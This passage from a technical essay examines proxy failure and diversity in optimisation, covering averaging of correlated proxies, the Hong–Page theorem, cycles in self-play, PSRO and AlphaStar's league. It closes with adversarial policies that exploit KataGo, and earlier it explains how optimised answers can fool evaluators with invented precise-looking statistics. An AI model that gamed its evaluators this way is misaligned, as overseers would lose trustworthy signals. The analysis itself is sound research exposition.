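- Every available proxy departs from the true objective somewhere.
- The proxies, or the agents, err in different cases.
- Something in training or selection makes use of these differences.
- The differences survive optimisation.

If all four hold, an agent that exploits an error in one proxy gains little, because the others do not share the error. The argument fails if any of the four is false.

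Some proxies are error-free. A proof checker can establish whether a formal proof is valid, so for someone who wants only valid proofs, averaging the checker's result with the opinions of less reliable judges would make the score less accurate.

Proxies with a common origin may make the same errors. In El and Zou's experiment, for example, one model played all the simulated readers, so the readers may have shared that model's blind spots. Reward models trained on the same ratings can also share blind spots.

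Differences among agents give no protection if the designer deploys whichever agent scores highest on one shared proxy. They can even do harm, because when the extra variety affects only the proxy's errors, the highest score owes more to luck, as it did with noisier scores in the best-of-100 calculation. To benefit from the differences, the designer might average several scores, send cases of disagreement to a person, or make the agents compete with each other.

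Finally, optimisation can remove the differences between agents. Replacing losing agents with copies of winners does so directly, and agents that learn from each other may converge. Keeping groups of agents separate slows this convergence but does not guarantee diversity, because groups that train on the same proxy may each find the same way to exploit it.

### How far averaging helps

The benefit of averaging depends on the *error correlation*, the degree to which several proxies are wrong in the same cases. Suppose each of N proxies equals the true value plus an error with mean 0 and variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Each pair then has covariance ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, and taking the average divides the total by N²:

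variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The table applies this to ten proxies with σ² = 1. It also gives the number of independent proxies that would do equally well, and the expected true value of the candidate a designer would select by taking the highest average out of 100. Values and errors are normally distributed, as before.

| Error correlation | Variance of the average error | Equivalent number of independent proxies | Winner's expected true value |
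|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.81 |

With a single proxy the winner's expected true value is 1.77, and with perfect information it is 2.51. Ten proxies with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore hardly better than one. Adding more doesn't help much, because (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero as N grows but ρ remains. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million proxies leave a variance of 0.5. Finding one proxy with different errors can help more than adding many similar ones.

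Even a low correlation between errors does not guarantee protection under strong optimisation. The variance formula describes the error for a typical candidate, but optimisation searches for untypical ones. A candidate's average score is too high when its errors all point upwards instead of cancelling, so a search for high scores tends to select such candidates.

Suppose ten evaluators each wrongly approve 10 per cent of bad answers, independently of one another. Only one bad answer in ten billion would fool them all. Now suppose that one bad answer in a thousand contains something that fools every evaluator, such as an invented but precise-looking statistic. A search through a thousand bad answers will find one on average, and adding more evaluators with the same weakness does not help. Yet the correlation between any two evaluators' mistakes on bad answers is less than 0.01, so a designer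 who measured it on a random sample would conclude that the evaluators were almost independent.

### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for diversity comes from Hong and Page (2004). *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* claims that a team selected at random from a diverse pool outperforms a team of the best individual performers. The argument does not rely on errors cancelling. Page explains in *Making the Difference* that the benefit in problem solving comes from combining different tools, not from the portfolio effect, in which averaging reduces risk.

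In their model, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one solution is better than all the others. A solver is a rule that takes any starting solution and returns one at least as good. Using the same rule again changes nothing. Solvers in a group take turns to improve on the current solution until none of them can. The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- All solvers use the same values.
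- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver moves to a different one.
- One solver has a higher average result than any other.

Under these conditions, Hong and Page draw solvers at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. They conclude that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers from a larger random draw.

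*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the assumptions. Each solver's column shows the solution it returns from each starting point.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If all starting points are equally likely, solver 1 averages 0.75 and the others 0.69. Extra copies of solver 1 add nothing, because they all get stuck at b. The three solvers together always reach d. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81, so two weaker solvers with different abilities beat any number of copies of the best one.

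### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson rejects both the theorem and the conclusions people drew from it. She shows that the theorem is false as stated because it also needs the condition that no two solutions have the same value, since otherwise a solver might move between equal solutions without improving. With that condition added, she argues, the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The full pool always succeeds, the best solver alone sometimes fails, and copies of the best solver are no better than one.

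She illustrates the proof with a pool of six solvers and a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group that contains all six. Ten thousand throws almost certainly produce at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of it. The first group wins because it has every available solver and the second has only one. Page had applied the theorem to hiring, but the comparison only makes sense for algorithms, which a programmer can copy, and not for people. Romaniega goes further and argues that ability outweighs diversity in a similar model with more realistic assumptions, including that solvers are not copied.

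Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replies that Thompson's objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, although he values her discussion of randomness. The theorem holds once the missing condition is added. Though simple, it can still be useful because it shows that the best team need not consist of the best individuals. It does not show how often that happens in practice.

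Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) considers the main support for the claim. Grim and colleagues repeated it with 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12. It tried them in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. Groups of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for groups of the nine best individual solvers, and the random group won in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. The best solvers did worse together because they were too similar; in one run, all nine used steps of 4 and 12.

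Thompson attributes the random groups' success to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by counting the positions where their lists of steps differed. By this measure, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are as different as possible, although they contain the same steps. Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity by this measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

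Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step sizes as possible, and these significantly outperformed random groups. This supports the diversity explanation, provided the measure captures the differences that matter to the search. Thompson's result can also be read as a small case of proxy failure, though she does not describe it that way. The rating was a proxy for useful variety, and maximising it produced groups that were worse than random ones.

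The advantage of random groups also depends on the problem. When Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscape, so that neighbouring points had similar values, groups of the best individuals eventually did slightly better than random groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). Solvers that did well on one smooth landscape also tended to do well on another. This was not true of random landscapes, so the "best" solvers there were mostly lucky. With a wider choice of step sizes, random groups regained their lead even on smooth landscapes. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability.

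For proxy failure, the most important assumption is that all solvers use the same values. If those values are a proxy for the true objective, a diverse group may just be better at optimising the proxy. Suppose the values in Romaniega's example are proxy scores that match the true values except at d, whose true value is 0. Copies of solver 1 stop at b from half the starting points, so their average true value is 0.25. The diverse group always reaches d, so its average true value is 0. Here strategy diversity makes the proxy failure worse, and only a second score that rates d differently could reveal the problem.

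## Win rate against current opponents: cycles and population size

Training in a competitive game usually raises an agent's win rate against the opponents currently in the population. If the designer wants an agent that does well against any possible opponent, that win rate is a proxy for the goal.

Self-play treats wins against an agent's latest version as a proxy for improvement. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that this assumes that an agent which beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in a *transitive* game, where an agent that beats B also beats everyone B beats. It can fail when the game contains a *cycle*, a set of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. An agent can then move around the cycle, winning at every step without ever improving. *Forgetting*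 is the usual symptom. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that agents in self-play may lose the ability to beat earlier versions of themselves.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives the main theory of when a population prevents this. The paper does not mention Goodhart's law, so reading its results as a case of proxy failure is an interpretation.

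### Rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy

Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth strategy, T, that beats the other three. A learner keeps a population of fixed size. At each step, it finds the strategies whose average score against the population is above zero, adds the one with the lowest average score against all four strategies, and drops the population's oldest member. Rock, paper and scissors tie for the lowest average score against all four, since each beats one strategy and loses to two. The learner may add copies of strategies already in the population.

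Choosing the weakest improvement is a pessimistic model of training that accepts the first improvement found. Czarnecki and colleagues use the same rule in their experiments. The table gives each strategy's average score against several populations.

| Population | Rock | Paper | Scissors | T | Learner adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Paper |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | Scissors |
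| Scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | Rock |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | T |
| Rock, rock, rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Paper |
| Rock, rock, paper | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 | +1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper, paper | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +1 | Paper or scissors |

With one opponent, the learner cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new strategy wins every game against the current opponent but loses to two of the other three strategies. This is a proxy failure by the test used earlier, because the same learner would have picked T immediately if it had scored candidates against all four strategies.

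When the population contains one each of rock, paper and scissors, each of those three averages zero against it. Only T scores above zero, so the learner must add T. After that, only another T scores above zero, so the cycling stops.

A population of three copies of rock behaves much like a single rock. Paper takes over, then scissors, then rock again. The population never contains all three styles at once, so the learner always finds something weaker than T to add. A larger population protects the learner only if it covers the styles. Balduzzi and colleagues represent a population by the set of all mixtures of results that its members can produce, and show that adding a duplicate leaves this set unchanged.

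Missing styles can also make a useful strategy look worthless. In a population of rock and paper, rock loses to paper and has no use until scissors appears. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that it is always possible that an agent which seems inferior to another belongs to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people play for enjoyment resemble this example on a much larger scale. In their *spinning-top hypothesis*, height represents *transitive strength*, the part of skill that carries over to all opponents, and width represents how much cycling there is among strategies of similar strength. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends. It narrows towards the strongest strategies because their results depend more on skill than on matching one style against another, and towards the weakest because few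 strategies lose to every opponent.

Their reasoning starts from what keeps people playing. Players want to improve with practice, which requires a strong transitive component that plain rock-paper-scissors lacks. Players also want a choice of styles that counter one another, which produces cycles.

The paper's abstract claims to prove that a wide class of games has this shape, but the theorem is narrower. It covers games in which the players can exchange information through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Strategies can then identify themselves through their opening moves and afterwards follow a prearranged table of who lets whom win. With n bits of information, 2ⁿ strategies can follow any such table, including one that forms a single cycle. In Go, for example, each player could identify itself by the order in which it fills its own half of the board, and Black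 could then resign or play on as the table requires. This yields a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

The theorem therefore proves that huge cycles exist, but not that they lie in the middle of the strength range or that the game narrows above them. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper and rely on experiments as evidence for the shape. They also acknowledge that people are unlikely to play strategies of this kind.

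### Layers and the size of the population

Czarnecki and colleagues begin with an idealised *layered game* to work out how large a population must be. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. From the bottom layer to the top, the number of strategies per layer rises to a peak and then falls. Rock-paper-scissors with T has two layers, with T alone on top and the other three strategies below.

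Their Proposition 3 concerns a learner with a population of fixed size that replaces one member at each step with a strategy that beats *every* current member. The learner reaches the top layer if its population is large enough. If at least one member is above the widest layer, the population is large enough when it has at least as many members as the strongest member's layer has strategies. If all the members are below the widest layer, it needs at least as many members as the widest layer has strategies.

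The proof is easiest to follow for a learner that always drops its oldest member. A newcomer has to beat the strongest current members, and no strategy from a lower layer can do that, so the newcomer comes from their layer or a higher one. It can't be a copy of a current member, because a strategy only draws with itself. Suppose newcomers keep coming from the same layer. If the population has room for the whole layer, it soon contains every strategy in that layer. The next newcomer has to beat all of them, so it must come from a higher layer. Higher layers are smaller, so the same population has room for each of them too.

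Proposition 3 is consistent with the example of three copies of rock, even though it is stated only in terms of the number of places, because the two use different rules for the learner. A learner that must beat every member starts from three rocks, adds paper, and then adds T, which alone beats both rock and paper. This rule prevents the learner from adding duplicates, so the population's coverage grows by itself. A learner that only needs a positive average can keep adding papers.

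The proposition also assumes that the learner finds a suitable strategy whenever one exists, which no practical training method guarantees. Designers can't use it to decide how many agents to train, because measuring the widest layer requires searching the entire game. Czarnecki and colleagues note that anyone who could do that could solve the game instead. They offer the result as an explanation of why training against a limited set of past opponents can work.

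### Nash clusters

Real games seldom divide into clean layers, since a strong strategy may lose to a particular weak one. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore group strategies by *Nash clustering*. They find a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and put every strategy that has positive probability in it into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies, find an equilibrium of the remaining game to get the second cluster, and repeat until no strategies are left. If there are several equilibria, they use the one that spreads its probability most evenly, which is always unique. In the four-strategy game, the first cluster is T and the second is rock, paper and scissors.

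The ranking applies to clusters of strategies, not individual strategies. When two clusters play each other, each using its best mixture of strategies, the earlier cluster does at least as well as the later one on average. A strategy in the earlier cluster may still lose to one in the later cluster.

By Theorem 3, if a population contains a full Nash cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a better cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues call this a guarantee of transitive improvement. It follows from how they build the clusters. The equilibrium behind each cluster is a mixture of its members that does not lose on average to any strategy in the same cluster or a worse one. A strategy that beats every member also beats this mixture, so it must belong to a better cluster.

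The designer does not have to know which cluster the population covers, and weaker agents in the population do no harm. But the theorem again assumes that the newcomer beats every agent in the population. A population of two rocks, one paper and one scissors contains the full second cluster. A new paper beats both rocks, draws with the existing paper and loses to scissors, so its average score is +0.25. A learner that requires only a positive average can therefore add another paper, although all three styles are already present. Practical training usually raises an average score, so the weight given to each opponent can matter as much as which opponents are included.

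Czarnecki and colleagues prove these results for deterministic strategies and leave random ones to later work. They argue that neural-network agents become almost deterministic as training progresses.

### Tests on sampled strategies

Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ deterministic strategies that behave differently, so Czarnecki and colleagues worked with samples. They studied eight small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game, they generated agents with two standard search algorithms, including some agents that tried to lose. They varied the agents' strength by changing how far each one searched, and their style by changing the random seed. After removing duplicates, they had about 1,000 agents per game. Every pair played two games, with each agent moving first in one. They also used results from 900 agents trained for the video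 game StarCraft II.

In all nine cases, the Nash clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller at both ends. The sampling contributed to this pattern. Czarnecki and colleagues included players that tried to lose in order to fill in the low-strength end. The StarCraft agents never tried to lose, but the later ones had trained to beat the earlier ones, which made the earliest agents look as if they did. Czarnecki and colleagues say this sample describes the training system more than StarCraft itself.

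They then ran the learner from the four-strategy example on each table of results, starting from the weakest agents. Small populations cycled. Somewhat larger ones became stronger but got stuck in cycles before reaching the best strategies. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment.

This is evidence that larger populations help even when newcomers only have to win on average, a case the theorems do not cover. The test is still idealised, because the learner picked from a ready-made list of agents and always found a strategy that met its rule. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover such a strategy, and may find one that beats the population through a trick but loses to all other opponents.

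### The Disc game, the Elo game and Blotto

Czarnecki and colleagues ran the same analysis on artificial games that should not look like spinning tops. In the *Disc game*, devised by Balduzzi and colleagues, each agent is a point on a disc. A line through the agent and the centre splits the disc in half, and the agent beats everyone on one side and loses to everyone on the other. The margins are larger when both agents are further from the centre. Wins and losses balance exactly over the whole disc, so no agent is stronger than another overall, and training cycled at every population size tested.

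A larger population cannot help here because no agent beats all the others. An agent at the exact centre would draw with everyone and have zero exploitability, but a learner that looks for positive scores would never add it. Populations whose members reproduce according to their success can also cycle without settling. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) explains this for rock-paper-scissors, where the shares of the three moves keep changing.

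In the *Elo game*, by contrast, each agent has a single Elo rating, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. An agent that beats the current opponent more than half the time has a higher rating, so it would also do better than that opponent against everyone else. Win rate is therefore a sound proxy for strength, even with a population of one. The opponent still has to be reasonably close in strength, because an agent that already wins nearly every game gets almost no signal about how to improve, as Balduzzi and colleagues note.

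Average win rate can misrank agents even in a game without cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players, in which A beats B and C 55 per cent of the time and B beats C 95 per cent of the time. A is the only player favoured against both opponents, yet its average win rate is 55 per cent and B's is 70 per cent, so B also receives the higher Elo rating. A learner that maximised average win rate would choose B, which scores well mainly because it beats the weakest player so often. The paper places real games on a spectrum between fully transitive and fully cyclic, and finds that a rating system with more than one number per player predicts results better than Elo.

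In the version of *Blotto* that Czarnecki and colleagues used, two players each divide 10 units among 5 fields, and a player wins a field by putting more units there. The Nash clusters kept growing as strategies got stronger, so better play required more variety. Because the fields are interchangeable, a good division is predictable unless the player also varies which field gets which share. Kuhn poker, a small card game, showed a similar pattern. Whether a population can become less diverse as it improves therefore depends on the game, and hidden or simultaneous choices may be a sign that it can't.

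### Cycles in human chess

The sampled agents came from search algorithms, whose styles may differ from people's. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human games. They collected over a billion games from two online chess servers, Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. A band's score against another was its average result, with both colours counted equally.

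Nash clusters and three-way cycles both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020 on Lichess and in the 2019 games from FICS. *JiangJun* (2023) also reports a spinning-top shape in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The chess evidence is weaker than its size suggests. Each rating band averages over many players with different styles, which hides the differences that produce cycles between individuals. A three-way cycle among bands requires a lower-rated band to beat a higher-rated one on average, and between neighbouring bands that can happen by chance. Czarnecki and colleagues found that adding random noise to an Elo game made its Nash clusters grow considerably. Where two bands had never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result predicted by the bands' Elo ratings. Those entries are transitive by construction, so they may account for some of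 the narrowing at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players.

Sanjaya and colleagues also ran the fixed-size learner on their tables, with copies forbidden. It converged when the population had at least 50 members, and the largest clusters were not much bigger than 50, but the smallest population that worked did not always match the largest cluster. They give two reasons for the mismatch. First, covering one full cluster guarantees that the next newcomer comes from a better cluster, but not that the population will then cover that cluster. Second, the guarantee about size holds for layered games, and Nash clusters are only a looser version of those layers. Their learner also added strategies that won on average, while both theorems require a win over every member. Cluster size is therefore a rough guide to how many agents a designer needs.

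### Learners that write or train their own strategies

Cycles also appear when a learner has to produce new strategies instead of picking them from a list. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. They first evolved programs separately against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, the evolved programs beat or drew with 96 per cent of the human programs, but the average evolved program did so against only 28 per cent, so winning against the training opponent was a poor guide to general strength.

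They then evolved programs in rounds, each time against the champions of earlier rounds. Extending the history from one champion to ten reduced the number of three-way cycles by 77 per cent. They also tested the champions against 317 held-out programs written by humans. The share of these programs that a champion beat or drew with rose over the rounds for every history length, including one. Cycling therefore did not prevent all progress, as one would expect in a game with a transitive part. Every round also started its search from all the earlier champions, so even the learner with a single opponent could build on its old programs.

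In later rounds, champions from separate runs behaved more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution. They do not mention the spinning-top model of games, but the pattern also fits its claim that strategies become less varied at high skill.

A drawback of training against older opponents is that an agent learns little from beating weak ones. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares two ways of training agents for Big 2, a card game. Agents that played against their current selves won 43.5 per cent of games against the hardest of three fixed opponents, compared with 40.6 per cent for agents that played against saved earlier versions. With a second learning method, the figures were 32.5 and 28.8 per cent respectively. The paper attributes the gap to short training and suggests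 that the variety might help over a longer run. Results against three fixed opponents also do not show which agent a determined opponent could exploit more easily.

Adding agents can even make swings larger when the agents have different roles. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), teacher models set reasoning problems for student models, and their rewards swung most with eight of each, less with four, and least with a single pair. These swings were not a sign of failure. When one model both set and solved the problems, it settled on problems it could nearly always solve, and even a single teacher and student avoided this.

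## Leagues and growing populations of opponents in practice

A population stops a learner from cycling only if it contains the right opponents. A practical method therefore needs a way to produce opponents and a rule for how often the learner meets each one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a general scheme called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It starts with one policy that moves at random and repeats four steps:

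1. Simulated games between the policies found so far fill a payoff table, which holds the average result of every pairing.
2. A solver turns the table into a mixture, which gives the probability of meeting each policy as an opponent. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which players can only pick policies from the table.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture. The opponents stay fixed in the meantime, so the new policy approximates a best response to the mixture.
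4. The new policy joins the population, and the loop starts again.

In rock-paper-scissors, with rock as the first policy, the loop finishes after two additions:

| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Exploitability of the mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third of each | 0 | Nothing scores above zero |

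Other mixtures turn PSRO into older methods. If all the probability goes to the newest policy, the learner trains only against its own last version and can cycle. Equal probabilities for all past policies give *fictitious play*, and equilibrium probabilities give the *double oracle* algorithm. With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, though it may have to find every strategy first, as it does here. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's guarantees do not hold outside two-player zero-sum games.

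In large games, best responses are only approximate, so when training fails to find a winning reply to the population, it is unclear whether one exists. Lanctot and colleagues also point out that a policy trained only against equilibrium play may do badly in parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. Their solvers therefore give every policy in the population at least a small probability of being played. This exposes the learner to more styles of play, but only those already in the population.

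The payoff table also takes a lot of computation to fill. With K policies for each of n players it has Kⁿ entries, so 30 policies each means 900 entries for two players and 24 million for five. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies game simulation as the part of the method that takes the most computation and proposes a version without it. Other recent work generates new policies differently. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each best response as a readable program instead of training an opaque neural network, as standard PSRO does. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses a similar loop to search for problem-solving programs.

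### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used a related method to train AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a *league* made up of twelve agents that trained at the same time and frozen copies of their earlier versions. All twelve started from networks trained to imitate human games. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

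The league had three kinds of agent, which differed mainly in their opponents:

- *Main agents*, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35 per cent of their games in self-play and 50 per cent against all past players. The other 15 per cent were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.
- *Main exploiters* trained only to beat the main agents, and practised on earlier versions when the current ones were too strong. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network.
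- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that beat every player in the league. The league stored copies of them under a similar rule, and reset them a quarter of the time.

An exploiter's role is to find a weakness, so it does not have to be a good all-round player. The main agents then have to fix that weakness because a frozen copy of the exploiter stays in the league.

Main agents and league exploiters chose past opponents by *prioritised fictitious self-play*. If an agent beats an opponent in a fraction x of their games, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where the designer chooses p > 0. For example, an agent that beats three past opponents in 90, 50 and 10 per cent of games would play them in 7, 33 and 60 per cent of its games with p = 1, and in 1, 23 and 76 per cent with p = 2. Vinyals and colleagues argue that maximising the average win rate can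 produce policies that are easy to exploit, whereas this weighting pushes the agent to beat every opponent. The weighting therefore brings training closer to the requirement in the population-coverage theorems that a newcomer beat every member.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in a simplified setting with one map, one race and shorter training. They first compared ways of choosing opponents in a league of only main agents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

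| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions was 25 percentage points below that of the top-rated method. A designer who looked only at the rating would have seen little reason to keep old opponents. But training only against old opponents produced much weaker agents.

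Exploiters made a larger difference to the rating. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The league as a whole also became harder to exploit. Vinyals and colleagues measured this by *relative population performance*, the result when two populations play each other, each using its equilibrium mixture. It rose from 6 per cent without exploiters to 35 per cent with main exploiters and 62 per cent with both kinds. The ratings may favour the full league somewhat, because the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from a full league run.

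Much of the league's variety came from human play. In the simplified setting, an agent trained without human data had a rating of 149. Part of the benefit of human data was basic skill, since an agent that only imitated people reached 936. But rewarding agents for following build orders sampled from human games, on top of the other uses of human data, raised the rating from 1,400 to 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues explain that random exploration is very unlikely to discover a strategy that takes thousands of correct steps before it brings any benefit.

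The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players on the game's official server. During training, they also improved against a held-out set of agents that followed 17 chosen strategies. Neither result measures how well they would do against someone who set out to find their weaknesses. The agents played on the server under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable the agents are under repeated play.

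### Diversity bonuses in PSRO

The league produces different opponents by giving agents different tasks. Several versions of PSRO instead give each new policy a *diversity bonus*, an extra reward for differing from existing policies. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that the usual bonuses can reward the wrong differences.

Most of these bonuses compare policies by their payoffs. Balduzzi and colleagues' version emphasises the opponents that a policy already beats. Another applies a determinant-based measure to the payoff table, and a third measures how far a new policy's payoffs lie from the nearest mixture of existing payoffs. According to Yao and colleagues, all are meant to enlarge the *gamescape*, the set of payoffs that mixtures of the population can produce against the current opponents.

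To test whether a larger gamescape helps, Yao and colleagues need to measure the strength of the whole population. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that calculating exploitability in PSRO requires a mixture over the population. The equilibrium mixture of rock and paper was pure paper, which has an exploitability of 1, but a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper has an exploitability of only 1/3. Yao and colleagues define *population exploitability* as the exploitability of the best mixture the population can form, which is 1/3 for rock and paper. Population exploitability never rises when PSRO adds a policy, whereas the exploitability of the equilibrium mixture can.

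They prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. Suppose rock is the only policy on both sides, and the rules also allow a player to resign immediately, which loses to every move. Adding resignation to one side's population enlarges its gamescape but leaves it just as exploitable, because paper beats both rock and resignation.

| New policy | Payoff against rock | Distance from rock's payoff of 0 | Population exploitability with rock |
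|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | +1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Resign | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Measured by payoffs, resigning differs from rock as much as paper does, but it adds nothing useful. PSRO would still choose paper here because the diversity bonus is added to the game score. In general, though, Yao and colleagues warn that without careful tuning, such a bonus encourages a player to lose deliberately to get unusual payoffs.

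A payoff bonus can also fail to reward a useful policy. Once resigning is in the population, scissors earns no bonus because the two have the same payoff against rock, even though adding scissors would lower population exploitability from 1 to 1/3.

Yao and colleagues' objection fits Goodhart's law, though they do not mention it. A diversity bonus is a proxy for how hard a population is to exploit, and optimising it can add variety without making the population any harder to exploit. Thompson's most diverse groups of problem solvers failed in much the same way.

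### Rewarding new mixtures

Their alternative compares how policies play, whatever the results. The *policy hull* is the set of all strategies that a designer can form by mixing the population's policies. Each new policy π maximises

score against the opponent's mixture + λ × distance from π to the nearest strategy in the hull,

where λ sets the weight of the bonus. The distance measures how differently two policies choose their actions, averaged over the situations that arise in play. It is zero for any policy that the population can already imitate by mixing. Finding the nearest strategy exactly is costly, so in practice Yao and colleagues sample strategies from the hull and use the smallest distance they find.

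Enlarging a population's hull can never raise its population exploitability, because the population can still form all the old mixtures. Yao and colleagues prove that if the best possible new policy no longer enlarges the hull, the population can already form a Nash equilibrium of the full game. This result holds for two-player zero-sum games and assumes that training finds the best possible new policy. They also prove that plain PSRO reaches an equilibrium in finite games, so the guarantee is mainly an advantage over the earlier diversity bonuses. Enlarging the hull does not always lower exploitability. For example, adding a policy that resigns enlarges the hull of a population that contains only rock, but the population exploitability stays at 1.

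The practical case for the method therefore rests on experiments. In a game built from the results of 888 StarCraft agents and in a simplified form of poker, it reached lower exploitability than the versions of PSRO it was compared with. The poker comparison left out two earlier diversity methods, one because it could not handle that kind of game and the other because its code was not available.

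Yao and colleagues could not compute exploitability in a larger version of the card game Goofspiel, so they compared the final agents head to head. Their agents won 57.8 per cent of games against plain PSRO, 63.0 per cent against a version that trains several best responses in parallel, and 64.2 per cent against Balduzzi and colleagues' diversity method. Plain PSRO also beat that diversity method, in 61.3 per cent of games, so in this case a bonus for the wrong kind of diversity did worse than no bonus. Win rates against three particular opponents are weaker evidence than the exploitability results. The best value of λ differed between games, and they offer no rule for choosing it.

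### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

A Go program can become very strong through self-play and still be exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which was trained by self-play. They trained an opponent, or *adversary*, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its moves, but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary's own network started out random and trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo.

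The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against the protected version and found a different weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

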